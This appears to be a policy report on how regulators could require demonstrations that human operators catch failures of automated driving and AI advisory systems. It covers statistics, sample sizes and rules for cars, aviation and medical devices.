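The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d′ of zero means the operator can't tell failures from normal operation. A positive c means the operator needs strong evidence before intervening, and a negative c means the operator intervenes readily.

In this invented example, the same operators supervise a system when they are fresh and again after a long, dull shift:

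| | Failures caught (H) | Needless interventions (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Low vigilance | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |

The operators have become slightly worse at recognising failures and much less willing to intervene. They would still have caught about 87% of failures if only their sensitivity had changed, but about 76% if only their criterion had changed. Making it easier to intervene, or assuring operators that nobody will blame them for a false alarm, might therefore help more than a clearer display.

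Operators may have good reasons for being reluctant. An ideal operator who wanted to minimise the total cost of errors would set the criterion at:

c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − r)/r × cost of a needless intervention / cost of a miss ]

Here r is the share of events that are failures. If misses and needless checks are equally bad, an operator with a d′ of 2.93 would catch 93% of failures when half of the AI's outputs are wrong, 76% when one in ten is wrong and only 46% when one in a hundred is. The operator's eyesight, knowledge and diligence are the same in all three cases. A developer who fills a test of an advisory tool with errors can therefore get a much higher detection rate than the tool's users will achieve. Misses usually do more harm than needless checks, which should make operators more willing to intervene, but a test with more errors than real use would still overstate the detection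 rate.

These calculations suit an advisory tool better than a car. A clinician may judge 40 outputs in a session, enough for a rough estimate of that person's d′ and c. A driver whom the tester can surprise only once provides a single hit or miss. The tester can pool results from many drivers and use harmless decoys to count needless interventions, but pooling drivers with different thresholds for intervening tends to make d′ look too low. The formulas also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials, so 10 hits out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

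A high d′ shouldn't be enough to pass. The operators in the example still have good sensitivity after their dull shift, yet they miss 30% of failures. The test should also set a separate limit on needless interventions. If an AI tool produces 1,000 correct outputs a day and operators intervene on 5% of them, the hospital has to deal with 50 needless interventions a day and may well tell its staff to intervene less.

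### How many people must succeed

Suppose a share p of all users would handle a particular failure safely. The chance that n randomly chosen users all do so is p multiplied by itself n times. After a test in which everyone succeeds, the tester can ask how low p could be without making that result too surprising. By convention, "too surprising" means that it would happen less than 5% of the time:

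pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this value the lower 95% confidence bound. It gives these results for tests without a single failure:

| Participants, all successful | Lowest success rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The EU's rules on drowsiness warnings require at least ten participants, and US guidance on medical devices uses 15 users per group. Even if everyone in a group that small passes, about a fifth or a quarter of all users could still fail.

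If some participants fail, the tester adds up the probabilities of every result at least as good as the one observed. To show a 95% success rate, the tester needs 93 participants if one of them fails and 124 if two do. For comparison, 72% of the 76 Volvo drivers without automatic braking avoided the obstacle, which gives a lower bound of about 63% on the success rate.

A good product can fail a small test. If 99% of users would cope, the chance that all 59 participants succeed is only 55%, so a test that requires this would fail almost half of such products. A test of 93 people that allows one failure would pass 76% of them, and a test of 124 that allows two would pass 87%. Developers who are confident in their product therefore have a reason to pay for a bigger test.

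Developers have to choose the test plan beforehand. A developer can't test 59 people, see one failure and then recruit another 34, because this gives a poor system two chances to pass. For a system whose true success rate is exactly 95%, the second chance raises the probability of passing from about 5% to 7.5%.

All these figures are valid only if the participants are a random sample of users. If the volunteers are younger or keener than the people who will buy the car, buyers' true success rate could be below the calculated bound, and adding more volunteers of the same kind won't correct this.

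### Twenty out of twenty

Car engineers often treat 20 successes by 20 participants as enough proof that drivers can control a system. They usually trace the rule to ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), a voluntary guide to driver assistance systems from the European carmakers' association. The code lets developers base the final proof on a test with "naive subjects", the judgement of an expert panel, or a direct recommendation from the development team, so they can follow it without testing anyone.

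Requiring 20 successes out of 20 works fairly well for rejecting bad systems. If only 72% of drivers would cope, the chance of 20 straight successes is about one in 700. But if 90% would cope, the system would pass 12% of the time, and a pass shows only that at least 86% of drivers would cope. That may be adequate for a rare fault that tugs the wheel slightly, but it is poor evidence that drivers could handle a fault that could kill someone.

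The later European code for automated driving, *CoP ADF* (2022), comes from EUCAR, the car industry's research council. It asks developers whether they can sign off controllability on the basis of trials with customers, expert assessments or both. The question is yes-or-no and specifies no success rate. The code comes closer to what HFES wants when it asks whether elderly or unwell drivers could control the car after a failure, and whether the developer knows how drivers' other activities affect the speed and quality of takeovers.

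Controllability also has a formal role in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics in production cars. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could prevent it. The controllability classes run from C0, for hazards that drivers can generally control, to C3, for those that are difficult or impossible to control (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). A lower class means less demanding safety requirements for the electronics, so a developer benefits from being optimistic about how well drivers can control a hazard.

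*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) says these ratings assume an average driver "in suitable condition" with standard training. This excludes the sleepy and distracted drivers whom HFES wants tests to cover. The paper adds that the rating generally rises to C3 for cars at Level 3 and above, because the person inside may not be able to control the car at all. A developer that wants a rating lower than C3 for a Level 3 car should have to produce evidence, which could come from a demonstration.

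A class means little as a test result unless the developer states the success rate it stands for. If a developer takes one of the middle classes to mean that at least 90% of drivers would cope, it needs 29 successes out of 29 to show this, and 20 out of 20 would not be enough. Shinde and colleagues propose a stricter practice for driverless cars, whose own backup systems have to take control. They would assign classes by the lower confidence bound and reject any claim that doesn't state the sample size, the definition of failure and the time available. The same rule would work just as well for human takeover.

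ISO 26262 also mainly covers malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where a car works as designed but has limitations, such as being unable to recognise a garbage bag. A good controllability rating for malfunctions therefore doesn't show whether drivers can handle the car's limitations.

### From a success rate to a number of accidents

Whether 86% is good enough depends on how often the system fails:

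unhandled failures per hour = failures per hour × share that operators don't handle

Suppose a car's automation fails dangerously once every 10,000 hours, and all 20 participants in a test take over safely. The true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, which would mean 1.4 unhandled failures per 100,000 hours. If 100,000 of these cars each drive themselves for 300 hours a year, the fleet will have about 3,000 failures a year, and up to 420 of them could go unhandled. The test can't rule out a number that high, but the real one may be far lower.

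A regulator can also set the pass mark from the risk it will tolerate. If it allows one unhandled failure per million hours and the system fails every 10,000 hours, operators may miss no more than 1% of failures. Showing that takes a test of 299 people with no misses. If the system fails every 100 hours, operators may miss only one failure in 10,000, and the test would need about 30,000 people. Nobody will run a test that large, so the developer would have to make failures rarer or have the system stop safely by itself.

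The calculation also shows why a single required success rate can't suit every product. Suppose car A fails every 1,000 hours and its drivers miss 4% of failures, while car B fails every 10,000 hours and its drivers miss 20%, because they pay less attention to a car that rarely fails. Car A has four unhandled failures per 100,000 hours and car B has two. A pass mark of 95% would approve car A and reject car B, even though car A is more dangerous.

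The argument for basing the pass mark on total risk is serious, but this approach would give developers a reason to understate how often their systems fail. Silent failures are easy to undercount because the system doesn't log them. Showing that a system fails less than once every 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, and someone has to check that none went unnoticed. A regulator could sensibly base the pass mark on the tolerable risk but also require a minimum operator success rate, however reliable the developer claims the system is.

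A system that can fail in several ways needs this calculation for each kind of failure, with the results added together. Otherwise, a high success rate on a common failure that operators handle easily could hide a low success rate on a rare failure that kills people.

### Comparison with manual operation

HFES's comparison with manual operation can give a different result from a fixed pass mark of, say, 95%. If a child runs out from between parked cars, perhaps only 70% of manual drivers could stop in time. An automated car whose drivers avoid the child 75% of the time would fail the fixed mark, even though it improves on manual driving in that situation. If 99% of manual drivers would avoid a stationary truck, an automated car whose drivers avoid it 95% of the time would pass, even though it makes that crash five times as likely.

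Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest two ways to define successful oversight: a person working with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than a person without it. Their experiment shows that these two standards can differ widely. They asked 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

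Half the participants judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer, which provided a baseline. Their unaided accuracy didn't fall significantly as the AI got worse. But with the AI's advice, average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants therefore easily beat the AI when it was always wrong, but did worse than people working unaided. Only six of the 48 reported, without being prompted, that the AI had become less reliable.

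Beating the AI alone is a poor criterion for how operators perform when the AI fails, because an operator who guesses can beat a system that is always wrong. Doing no worse than an unaided person is much closer to what HFES wants. Comparing operators with the AI alone is still informative when the AI is working well. In the first block, participants scored below the AI's 90%, so their involvement apparently made the results worse.

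The experiment lacked the pressures of a real clinic, and the AI deteriorated faster and further than most tools would. A more gradual decline might do less damage to each decision, but it would probably be even harder to notice.

Comparison with manual operation has two practical difficulties. The first is that it requires many participants. Suppose 95% of users would succeed either way and the regulator accepts a shortfall of up to 5 percentage points. The tester needs about 235 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the system is within this margin. If the regulator accepts 10 points, about 60 per group are enough, but the failure rate could then triple, from 5% to 15%, and still be within the margin.

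A developer may try to avoid this by running a small comparison and reporting that it found no significant difference. If 1 of 20 manual drivers and 4 of 20 drivers with automation crash, the difference isn't statistically significant, even though four times as many crashed with automation. The test was too small to determine whether automation makes crashes more likely.

The other difficulty is that some failures have no manual equivalent. A person driving by hand never has to correct an automated system that suddenly steers into the next lane. Comparison with manual operation is the fairer standard for hazards that would exist anyway, such as a child in the road, but the regulator needs to derive the pass mark from the tolerable risk when the automation creates the hazard.

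### Who counts, and how often

An overall success rate can hide a group of users who fail much more often than the rest. Suppose 114 of 120 participants (95%) succeed, but only 15 of the 20 who are over 70 (75%) do. A carmaker with many older customers would then see a failure rate well above 5%.

Requiring every subgroup to pass the full test would be too harsh. If a product with a true success rate of 99% had to achieve 59 out of 59 in each of five groups, it would pass only about 5% of the time. A more workable rule would set a lower minimum for a few groups the tester has reason to worry about. For example, requiring 19 successes out of 19 would show a success rate of at least 85%, which is enough to catch a serious problem.

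Repeated trials can exaggerate a result in the same way that a small subgroup can disappear in one. Twenty people who each succeed five times produce 100 successes, which would appear to show a success rate of at least 97%. But someone who copes once is likely to cope again, so the trials aren't independent. Statisticians often adjust for this with:

effective sample size = (people × trials per person) / [1 + (trials per person − 1) × ρ]

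Here ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 trials give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the lower bound drops to 91%. If everyone succeeds in every trial, ρ can't be estimated from the data. The cautious choice is then to treat the results as 20 independent trials, one per person, which lowers the bound to 86%.

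Dropping participants after the test can distort the result even more. Suppose a developer tests 62 people and three crash. It decides those three "weren't following instructions" and reports 59 successes out of 59. The reported result shows a success rate of at least 95%, while the full result shows at least 88%. The tester may reasonably exclude someone if the simulator breaks down before the failure begins, or if the person never reached the planned state of fatigue or distraction. Once the failure begins, every participant should count, even those who acted foolishly.

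A developer can also publish an accurate but misleading report by running several tests and reporting only the best one. If 90% of users can handle a system, the chance that all 20 users in a test succeed is 12%, but the chance of that happening in at least one of five such tests is 48%.

Preregistration makes these practices easier to detect. Before collecting any data, the tester files a dated plan stating the failures to stage, the definition of success, the number of participants, the grounds for excluding anyone, the subgroups and the pass mark. Schlicker and colleagues preregistered their heart-sound experiment, calculated their sample size in advance and excluded nobody. They expected doctors to benefit from having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In the last block, doctors who had to do this scored 52% and the others 65%, and the researchers reported that this contradicted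 their hypothesis.

A developer has more to lose from such a result than a university team does. The regulator should therefore keep the register itself and require developers to enter every test they start, including those they abandon.

### The objection that testing costs too much

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) sets out the case for checklists, which take fewer resources than tests with people. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that operators have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. Tests with people require specialists, their results may not carry over to other settings, and it is unclear how often developers should repeat them after updates or changes of staff. The paper suggests combining the two, for instance by testing when a checklist doesn't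 give a clear enough answer.

But a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer. The trained drivers in the third Volvo experiment would have satisfied most checklists, yet more than a quarter of them hit the obstacle. Langer and colleagues themselves warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant.

The cost of testing varies greatly between products. Testing six failures with 60 people each would cost $180,000 at an illustrative $500 a session. A carmaker can easily afford that, but a small company selling software to hospitals may not be able to. Rejecting a bad design is cheap because testing can stop early. If drivers fail as often as they did at Volvo, the first driver to fail will be about the fourth participant on average, and the developer can fix the problem before paying for the remaining sessions.

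Small companies could share the cost of testing a common display or alarm if the failures and the operators' work are the same. A company that can afford only 20 participants can still publish its result as evidence of a success rate of at least 86%, and regulators and buyers can decide which uses that rate is good enough for.

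## What road vehicle rules demand

In Europe and many other markets, a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a new model. Regulators could make that approval depend on a demonstration that drivers can take over in time, but their rules mostly require the car to monitor the driver, warn them if they seem inattentive, and stop if the warnings don't work. The table compares three sets of rules with the five parts of HFES's proposal.

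| | UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | EU distraction warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative users | Optional | No requirement | No takeover test |
| Realistic conditions | Track and road tests of the car | Track and road tests of the car | No takeover test |
| Detecting the failure | The car's job | Partly the driver's job, but no test of whether drivers can do it | Not covered |
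| Safe takeover in time | Usually at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself | Must be "controllable", with no success rate | Not covered |
| Low vigilance and competing tasks | Car checks that the driver is available | Car monitors hands and eyes | Car warns about long looks away |
| Must the maker supply evidence from people taking over? | No | No | No |

The EU's rule on drowsiness warnings does require human participants, but it tests the warning and not the takeover.

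### Level 3: waiting for the driver, then stopping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads with a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver may stop watching the road but must stay available to take over. The car manages the takeover in four steps.

1. It checks the driver. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't, it gives a warning. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds, the car has to issue a transition demand, the UN's term for a takeover request.
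2. It issues the demand. The car also does this when it detects a failure or an unexpected event, such as roadworks. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it has to leave itself enough time to stop first if nobody responds. The demand combines a visual signal with sound or vibration, and the car's own screens stop showing films or other entertainment.
3. It waits. The car keeps driving, and within 4 seconds it has to make the demand more insistent and add vibration. The driver can take over by steering, or by holding the wheel while the car confirms that they are attentive.
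4. It stops. If the driver hasn't responded, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², in its lane or somewhere safer if it can get there.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and another 160 or so while braking. It has to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions throughout, so if the driver never responds, the car should stop without crashing. This is close to HFES's request that AI revert to a safe state, and it makes the driver's reaction time much less critical than at Level 2.

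The 10-second figure isn't a finding about how long drivers need. Participants in Tomzig and colleagues' experiment, who had a chance to sleep and 30 seconds to respond, took 16.4 seconds on average. With a 10-second limit, many of them would have responded after the car had begun to stop. The availability check can also be slow. A driver who falls asleep just after giving two signs of being available might not get a transition demand for 45 seconds.

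The regulation relies heavily on the car detecting its own problems. It requires the system to "recognise all situations in which it needs to transition the control back", which in effect forbids failures that the system doesn't detect. If one happens anyway, the driver may be reading, as Level 3 allows, and can't reasonably be expected to catch it. The remedy has to be a more reliable car, because a demonstration with drivers wouldn't fix this.

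Regulators would learn much more from a demonstration about what happens after a driver responds. Drivers can count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road or checking a mirror, even if they don't understand the traffic. Once they take over, the car no longer has to bring itself to a stop, so a driver who grabs the wheel after 3 seconds and swerves into the next lane is in more danger than one who does nothing.

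Severe failures, such as a sudden loss of braking, also need testing with drivers. The car is allowed to begin stopping immediately, but the UN accepts that it may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements. It then has to "aim at enabling a safe transition of control", and the driver could have far less than 10 seconds to take over.

Manufacturers have to show the approval authority how they validated the system. Regulation 157 lists "testing with real end users" as one suitable method, along with hardware tests and road tests, but makes none of them compulsory. It also requires evidence that the system won't increase overall risk compared with manual driving. A car could meet that target and still cause crashes that ordinary drivers would have avoided, as in the earlier example of ten crashes falling to four.

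### Level 2: watching hands and eyes

At Level 2, the driver has to supervise constantly. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the body that writes these rules. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it, supervise it less and even confuse it with full automation.

Its main answer is to make the car monitor the driver. Under the original text, which took effect in September 2024, the car has to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether their eyes are on something relevant to driving. These are the latest times at which it must react to a driver who looks away and doesn't look back, at speeds above 10 km/h:

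| Time since the driver looked away | What the car has to do | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Tell the driver to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 s | Repeat this more forcefully, with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control | 397 m |
| 18 s | Start bringing the car to a safe stop | 550 m |

The limits for taking hands off the wheel are looser. After 5 seconds, or 10 if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, the car must prompt the driver to put their hands back. It must escalate the warning within another 10 seconds and begin stopping within 10 seconds of that. If a driver ignores the warnings long enough to trigger more than one automatic stop, the system must stay off for the rest of the trip.

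This sequence should catch a driver who is asleep or absorbed in a film, but it is too slow for many hazards. The driver in the earlier braking example had 4.0 seconds to start braking for a stationary vehicle, so they could look at a phone throughout and crash without receiving a warning. In Tempe, a 5-second limit would have triggered a warning about 1 second before impact, roughly when the operator looked up anyway.

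Short looks are also difficult to regulate. Drivers may count as visually engaged again after looking at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds. The regulation requires manufacturers to have some way of dealing with drivers who keep glancing away, but it doesn't limit how often they glance.

The bigger problem is measuring attention. UNECE defines disengagement as an inability to perceive, plan or make decisions safely, which is close to what matters, but it admits that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A system that checked only where drivers were looking would have detected little wrong with the Volvo drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road.

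### What "controllable" means

Regulation 171 also requires the car's actions to remain controllable, including when the system fails, reaches its limits or switches off. Manufacturers must allow for the time a driver might take to react, for instance by limiting how sharply the system steers or by changing the car's position in the lane.

UNECE defines controllability as a measure of "the probability that harm can be avoided", but it doesn't specify how high that probability must be, what reaction time to assume, or whose reaction time it should be. A manufacturer could assume an alert driver who responds in one second and design a car that is controllable only for that driver.

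The rules for silent failures rely on documents too. If a system has a limit it can't detect, such as a type of obstacle its sensors miss, the manufacturer must disclose the limit and justify to the authority why the car is still safe. The obvious justification is that the driver will notice. The regulation lets the authority accept a written argument for that claim instead of a demonstration that would test it.

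Authorities must check some situations in which the driver has to deal with the system's limits, including objects that are hard to detect. This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring a demonstration that drivers can do so. But it doesn't require ordinary drivers, a minimum number of drivers or a success rate, so a professional test driver who knows what is about to happen could carry out the whole check.

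Most of the prescribed track tests deliberately exclude driver intervention. They measure how well the car itself avoids stationary vehicles, pedestrians and other hazards, and their conditions forbid anyone from correcting the steering. To pass each basic test, a car needs two successful runs, and it gets a third run if it fails one of the first two. A car that succeeds in 70% of runs would pass about 78% of the time.

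The manufacturer must also provide evidence that the car succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. That standard is reasonable when an attentive driver is supervising the system. But regulators can approve a car that fails one test in ten without measuring how often drivers would catch the failure.

### What manufacturers have to report

After approval, manufacturers must notify the authority of any crash they learn of if the system was on during the crash or in the 5 seconds before it, and the crash set off an airbag or injured someone badly enough to need medical help. They must then investigate whether the system contributed. At least once a year, they must also report the distance driven with the system, the number of serious crashes, how often the car stopped because the driver didn't respond, and how often the system switched itself off.

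These reports can reveal a dangerous product, but they can't show how reliably drivers take over. Suppose a manufacturer reports 40 crashes in which the system failed to brake. Drivers missed 10% of these failures if they caught another 360, but only 0.1% if they caught another 39,960. The authority can't tell which is true because the required figures don't include takeovers started by the driver. Even if they did, someone would have to separate the takeovers that prevented harm from the many in which a driver was simply changing lanes or leaving the motorway.

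### Hands-free driving and the 2026 proposals

Amendments to Regulation 171 have since allowed hands-free driving on motorways by no longer requiring cars to prompt drivers there to hold the wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, an April 2026 proposal would extend hands-free use to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

The definition affects what drivers will have to notice. In May 2026, the carmakers' association OICA proposed that such roads should have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier between directions, and no junctions or marked pedestrian crossings at road level. Pedestrians and cyclists could still use them. OICA also proposed a test with a bicycle travelling along the road, which would show whether the car detects a cyclist, but not whether a driver with no hands on the wheel notices a cyclist the car has missed.

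A larger set of amendments went to the June 2026 session of the UN's vehicle regulation forum. They would let cars start manoeuvres themselves away from motorways, and also while the driver's hands are off the wheel. They include stronger monitoring and warnings, and controllability requirements for complex situations. These measures could make supervision safer, but drivers would also have more kinds of mistake to catch.

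The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, opposes hands-free driving under these rules. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, its automation specialist Frank Mütze objects that drivers remain fully legally responsible while the car does more of the driving. ETSC argues that people are notoriously bad at passive supervision. The Volvo results complicate its objection to hands-free driving, because requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't prevent crashes there.

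Regulators have also looked at drivers directly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists several 2025 papers by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The centre presented tests of Level 2 cars in April, a study of how well driver monitoring works in May, and studies of controllability and driver reactions in July. In November it submitted a justification for changing the alert that tells drivers to take control, and in December it proposed that manufacturers report manoeuvres a car starts while the driver is disengaged.

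Research like this can help regulators choose better limits for all cars, but it can't replace a demonstration for each system. Biondi and colleagues found that drivers' performance can differ from one Level 2 car to another.

### Distraction warnings and safety ratings

Since 7 July 2026, all new cars in the EU have needed a system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not the car has any automation. It has to warn drivers who look away for more than 6 seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h, or for more than 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 107 metres in 3.5 seconds.

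In Tempe, the 3.5-second limit would have produced a warning about 2.5 seconds before impact. That is much better than 1 second, and it might have been just enough.

A warning shows that the system measured the driver's gaze and applied a limit, but it doesn't prove that the driver looked up, understood the danger or still had time to act. The European Commission lists four types of distraction: visual, auditory, manual and cognitive. A gaze limit mainly addresses visual distraction, so a driver who stares at the road while thinking about an argument at work won't trigger a warning.

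Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, goes further than the legal minimum by also rewarding cars that detect repeated short glances away from the road, phone use and drowsiness. A rating can't keep a car off the market, but manufacturers care about their ratings, and Euro NCAP can raise its standards faster than a UN working group can agree on an amendment.

Driver monitoring is difficult to test fairly. Grover, who set out to develop a test protocol, notes that a camera must classify drivers correctly despite differences in skin tone and in the shape of their eyes and faces. Facial hair, make-up, hats and poor light can interfere. So monitoring needs tests with a representative range of people too, although testing how well the car detects a driver's state would not establish whether the driver can take over.

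The international motoring federation FIA commissioned MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025). The FIA European Bureau's *Expert Study on ADAS and DCAS* (2026) announced the study in January 2026 and presented driver trust, road safety and policy as its main subjects.

Trust ratings can help testers decide which failures to stage. If drivers trust cruise control more than other features, they may be slowest to notice when it doesn't brake, so testers should give that failure high priority. But the Volvo experiments showed that high trust can't count as evidence of safety.

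### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards don't require a takeover test for supervised driving systems. The road safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate after crashes and seek a recall. This reverses the burden of proof in HFES's proposal, since the agency has to find a defect in cars already on the road.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2021, but Tesla did not recall the cars until December 2023, when it strengthened the system's checks on drivers in about two million of them. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

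That is strong evidence that real drivers miss failures they could have caught. As with reports under Regulation 171, it doesn't give a miss rate, because nobody counted the failures that drivers handled. A demonstration before release could have supplied an estimate without waiting for the crashes.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas over reports that their supervised driving system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. The rule changes the agency had announced a month earlier mainly concerned vehicles without manual controls, in which no one is expected to take over.

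China is moving towards mandatory standards. In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft standard for combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2 systems. It would require cars to monitor drivers' hands and gaze. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Chinese representatives told a UN working group in May 2026 that the country also expected to approve standards for assisted parking by the end of 2026 and for automated parking in early 2027.

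Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car generally isn't liable for how it drives while the system is in control. They become liable again after the car issues a transition demand, which tells them to take over, and the period allowed for doing so ends. The length of that period matters legally as well as for safety, because a driver who needs longer could become responsible for a car they can't yet control. The government has not yet brought the full system into force.

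Drivers in Britain remain responsible when using supervised systems. To inform future regulation, the University of Leeds has studied their attentiveness for the Department for Transport, partly by interviewing companies that make monitoring systems. At the UN, the UK has proposed that manufacturers describe what a car will do if it finds the driver disengaged during a manoeuvre. This would give authorities something specific to check about the car's response, but not about the driver's.

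### Can monitoring replace a demonstration?

Critics sometimes understate the case for monitoring. A monitoring system watches every driver on every trip, whereas a demonstration samples perhaps 60 people on one afternoon. Monitoring can also respond to behaviour that no tester predicted, and it can prevent a dangerous state rather than just measure the danger. An authority can also inspect a monitoring system much more easily.

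Drivers are also likely to need monitoring. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a study in which drivers were significantly more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone when using assistance than when driving manually. A demonstration wouldn't stop them from doing that a year after buying the car.

But monitoring can reduce only the operator errors that come from behaviour it detects. In the earlier example, operators used phones on 10% of drives and mishandled 8.5% of failures overall. Halving phone use would lower that to 6.75%. If monitoring ended phone use altogether, operators would still mishandle 5% of failures, and only a test of how they take over would reveal this.

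Regulators also need takeover tests to decide how long drivers can look away before the car warns them. Without test results, a limit of 5 seconds is little more than a guess about what drivers can manage. Suppose a stationary vehicle appears just as drivers look away, and 95% avoid it when they look away for 1 second, 88% for 2 seconds and 60% for 4 seconds. If the pass mark is 90%, a warning at 5 seconds comes much too late for this hazard. The manufacturer could warn drivers sooner, lower the car's top speed or make it brake earlier, then test again.

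Drivers have to look at mirrors and instruments, so a very strict limit on looking away from the road will annoy them with warnings about every glance. Some will cover the camera or learn the smallest movement that stops the warnings. The manufacturer therefore has to test the warnings with people who want to look away, and count false alarms as well as missed distractions.

Carmakers already have methods for this kind of testing. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* lists driving simulators, test tracks and real traffic as ways to assess controllability, and describes how to study drivers early in development by simulating the hands-free function. Regulators could use the existing approval process, since manufacturers seeking approval under Regulation 171 already have to submit evidence that their monitoring and warnings are effective. UNECE could specify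 that this evidence must include takeovers by ordinary drivers who don't know a failure is coming, with a stated sample size and pass mark.

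## What aviation, nuclear and medical device regulators demand

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have tested operators for decades. All three may require a manufacturer to show how people cope with a product's failures before selling or running it, which car regulators mostly don't. The three sets of rules differ in how much they leave to judgement, and none specifies a success rate.

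| | Aircraft | Nuclear plants | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is tested | Trained pilots, sometimes the manufacturer's own | Qualified plant crews | At least 15 people from each group of intended users |
| Setting | Mock-up, simulator or aircraft, but documents are sometimes enough | Full simulator of the control room | Usually simulated use of the finished device |
| Failures | Agreed case by case | A planned range of accidents, equipment faults and faulty displays | Whatever the tasks that could cause serious harm involve |
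| What counts as a pass | The authority accepts the evidence | Crews meet criteria set in advance | No unacceptable risk remains that a better design could reduce |

### The flight-deck rule

A US rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1302 (eCFR, *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*), requires manufacturers to show that trained pilots can safely perform every task the cockpit equipment is meant for. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help pilots manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make, except those that come from poor manual flying, recklessness, malice or acting under threat.

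The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has an almost identical rule, CS 25.1302. In the text, which appears in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, EASA assumes the crew is "acting in good faith" instead of listing exclusions for recklessness and malice.

Both rules put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as HFES wants. What they accept as proof is another matter. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a non-binding guide to compliance, and the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) lists five methods:

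1. Statement of similarity: the manufacturer shows that the design closely resembles one already approved.
2. Design description: it submits drawings or a written explanation.
3. Calculation or analysis: it works out, for example, whether pilots can see all the instruments from their seats.
4. Evaluation: people try the design in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft. The equipment may differ from the final version, and FAA officials are usually absent.
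5. Test: people try equipment that matches the final design, with an FAA official present.

A manufacturer can use the first three methods without having a pilot try the equipment. The FAA expects more rigorous methods when a design is newer, more complex or more closely connected to other systems. This is sensible, but it gives manufacturers a reason to present a design as familiar. The guide also warns that two features approved on separate aircraft may not work together in one cockpit.

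Flight tests are the most realistic method, but many of the failures that matter most here can't be staged safely in the air and have to be tested in a simulator. The guide's chapter on compliance methods doesn't call for testing with tired or bored pilots.

### Three to five crews

The FAA's guide also doesn't specify how many pilots should take part. EASA's current guidance does, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) cites that guidance in recommending three to five crews, which can include crews from the certification authority.

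If five crews all handle a failure safely, the true success rate could still be as low as 55%, by the calculation used earlier for car drivers. With three crews, it could be as low as 37%. But even a test this small can find a common problem. If half of all crews would mishandle a failure, five crews have a 97% chance of including at least one that does, compared with only 23% if one crew in 20 would mishandle it.

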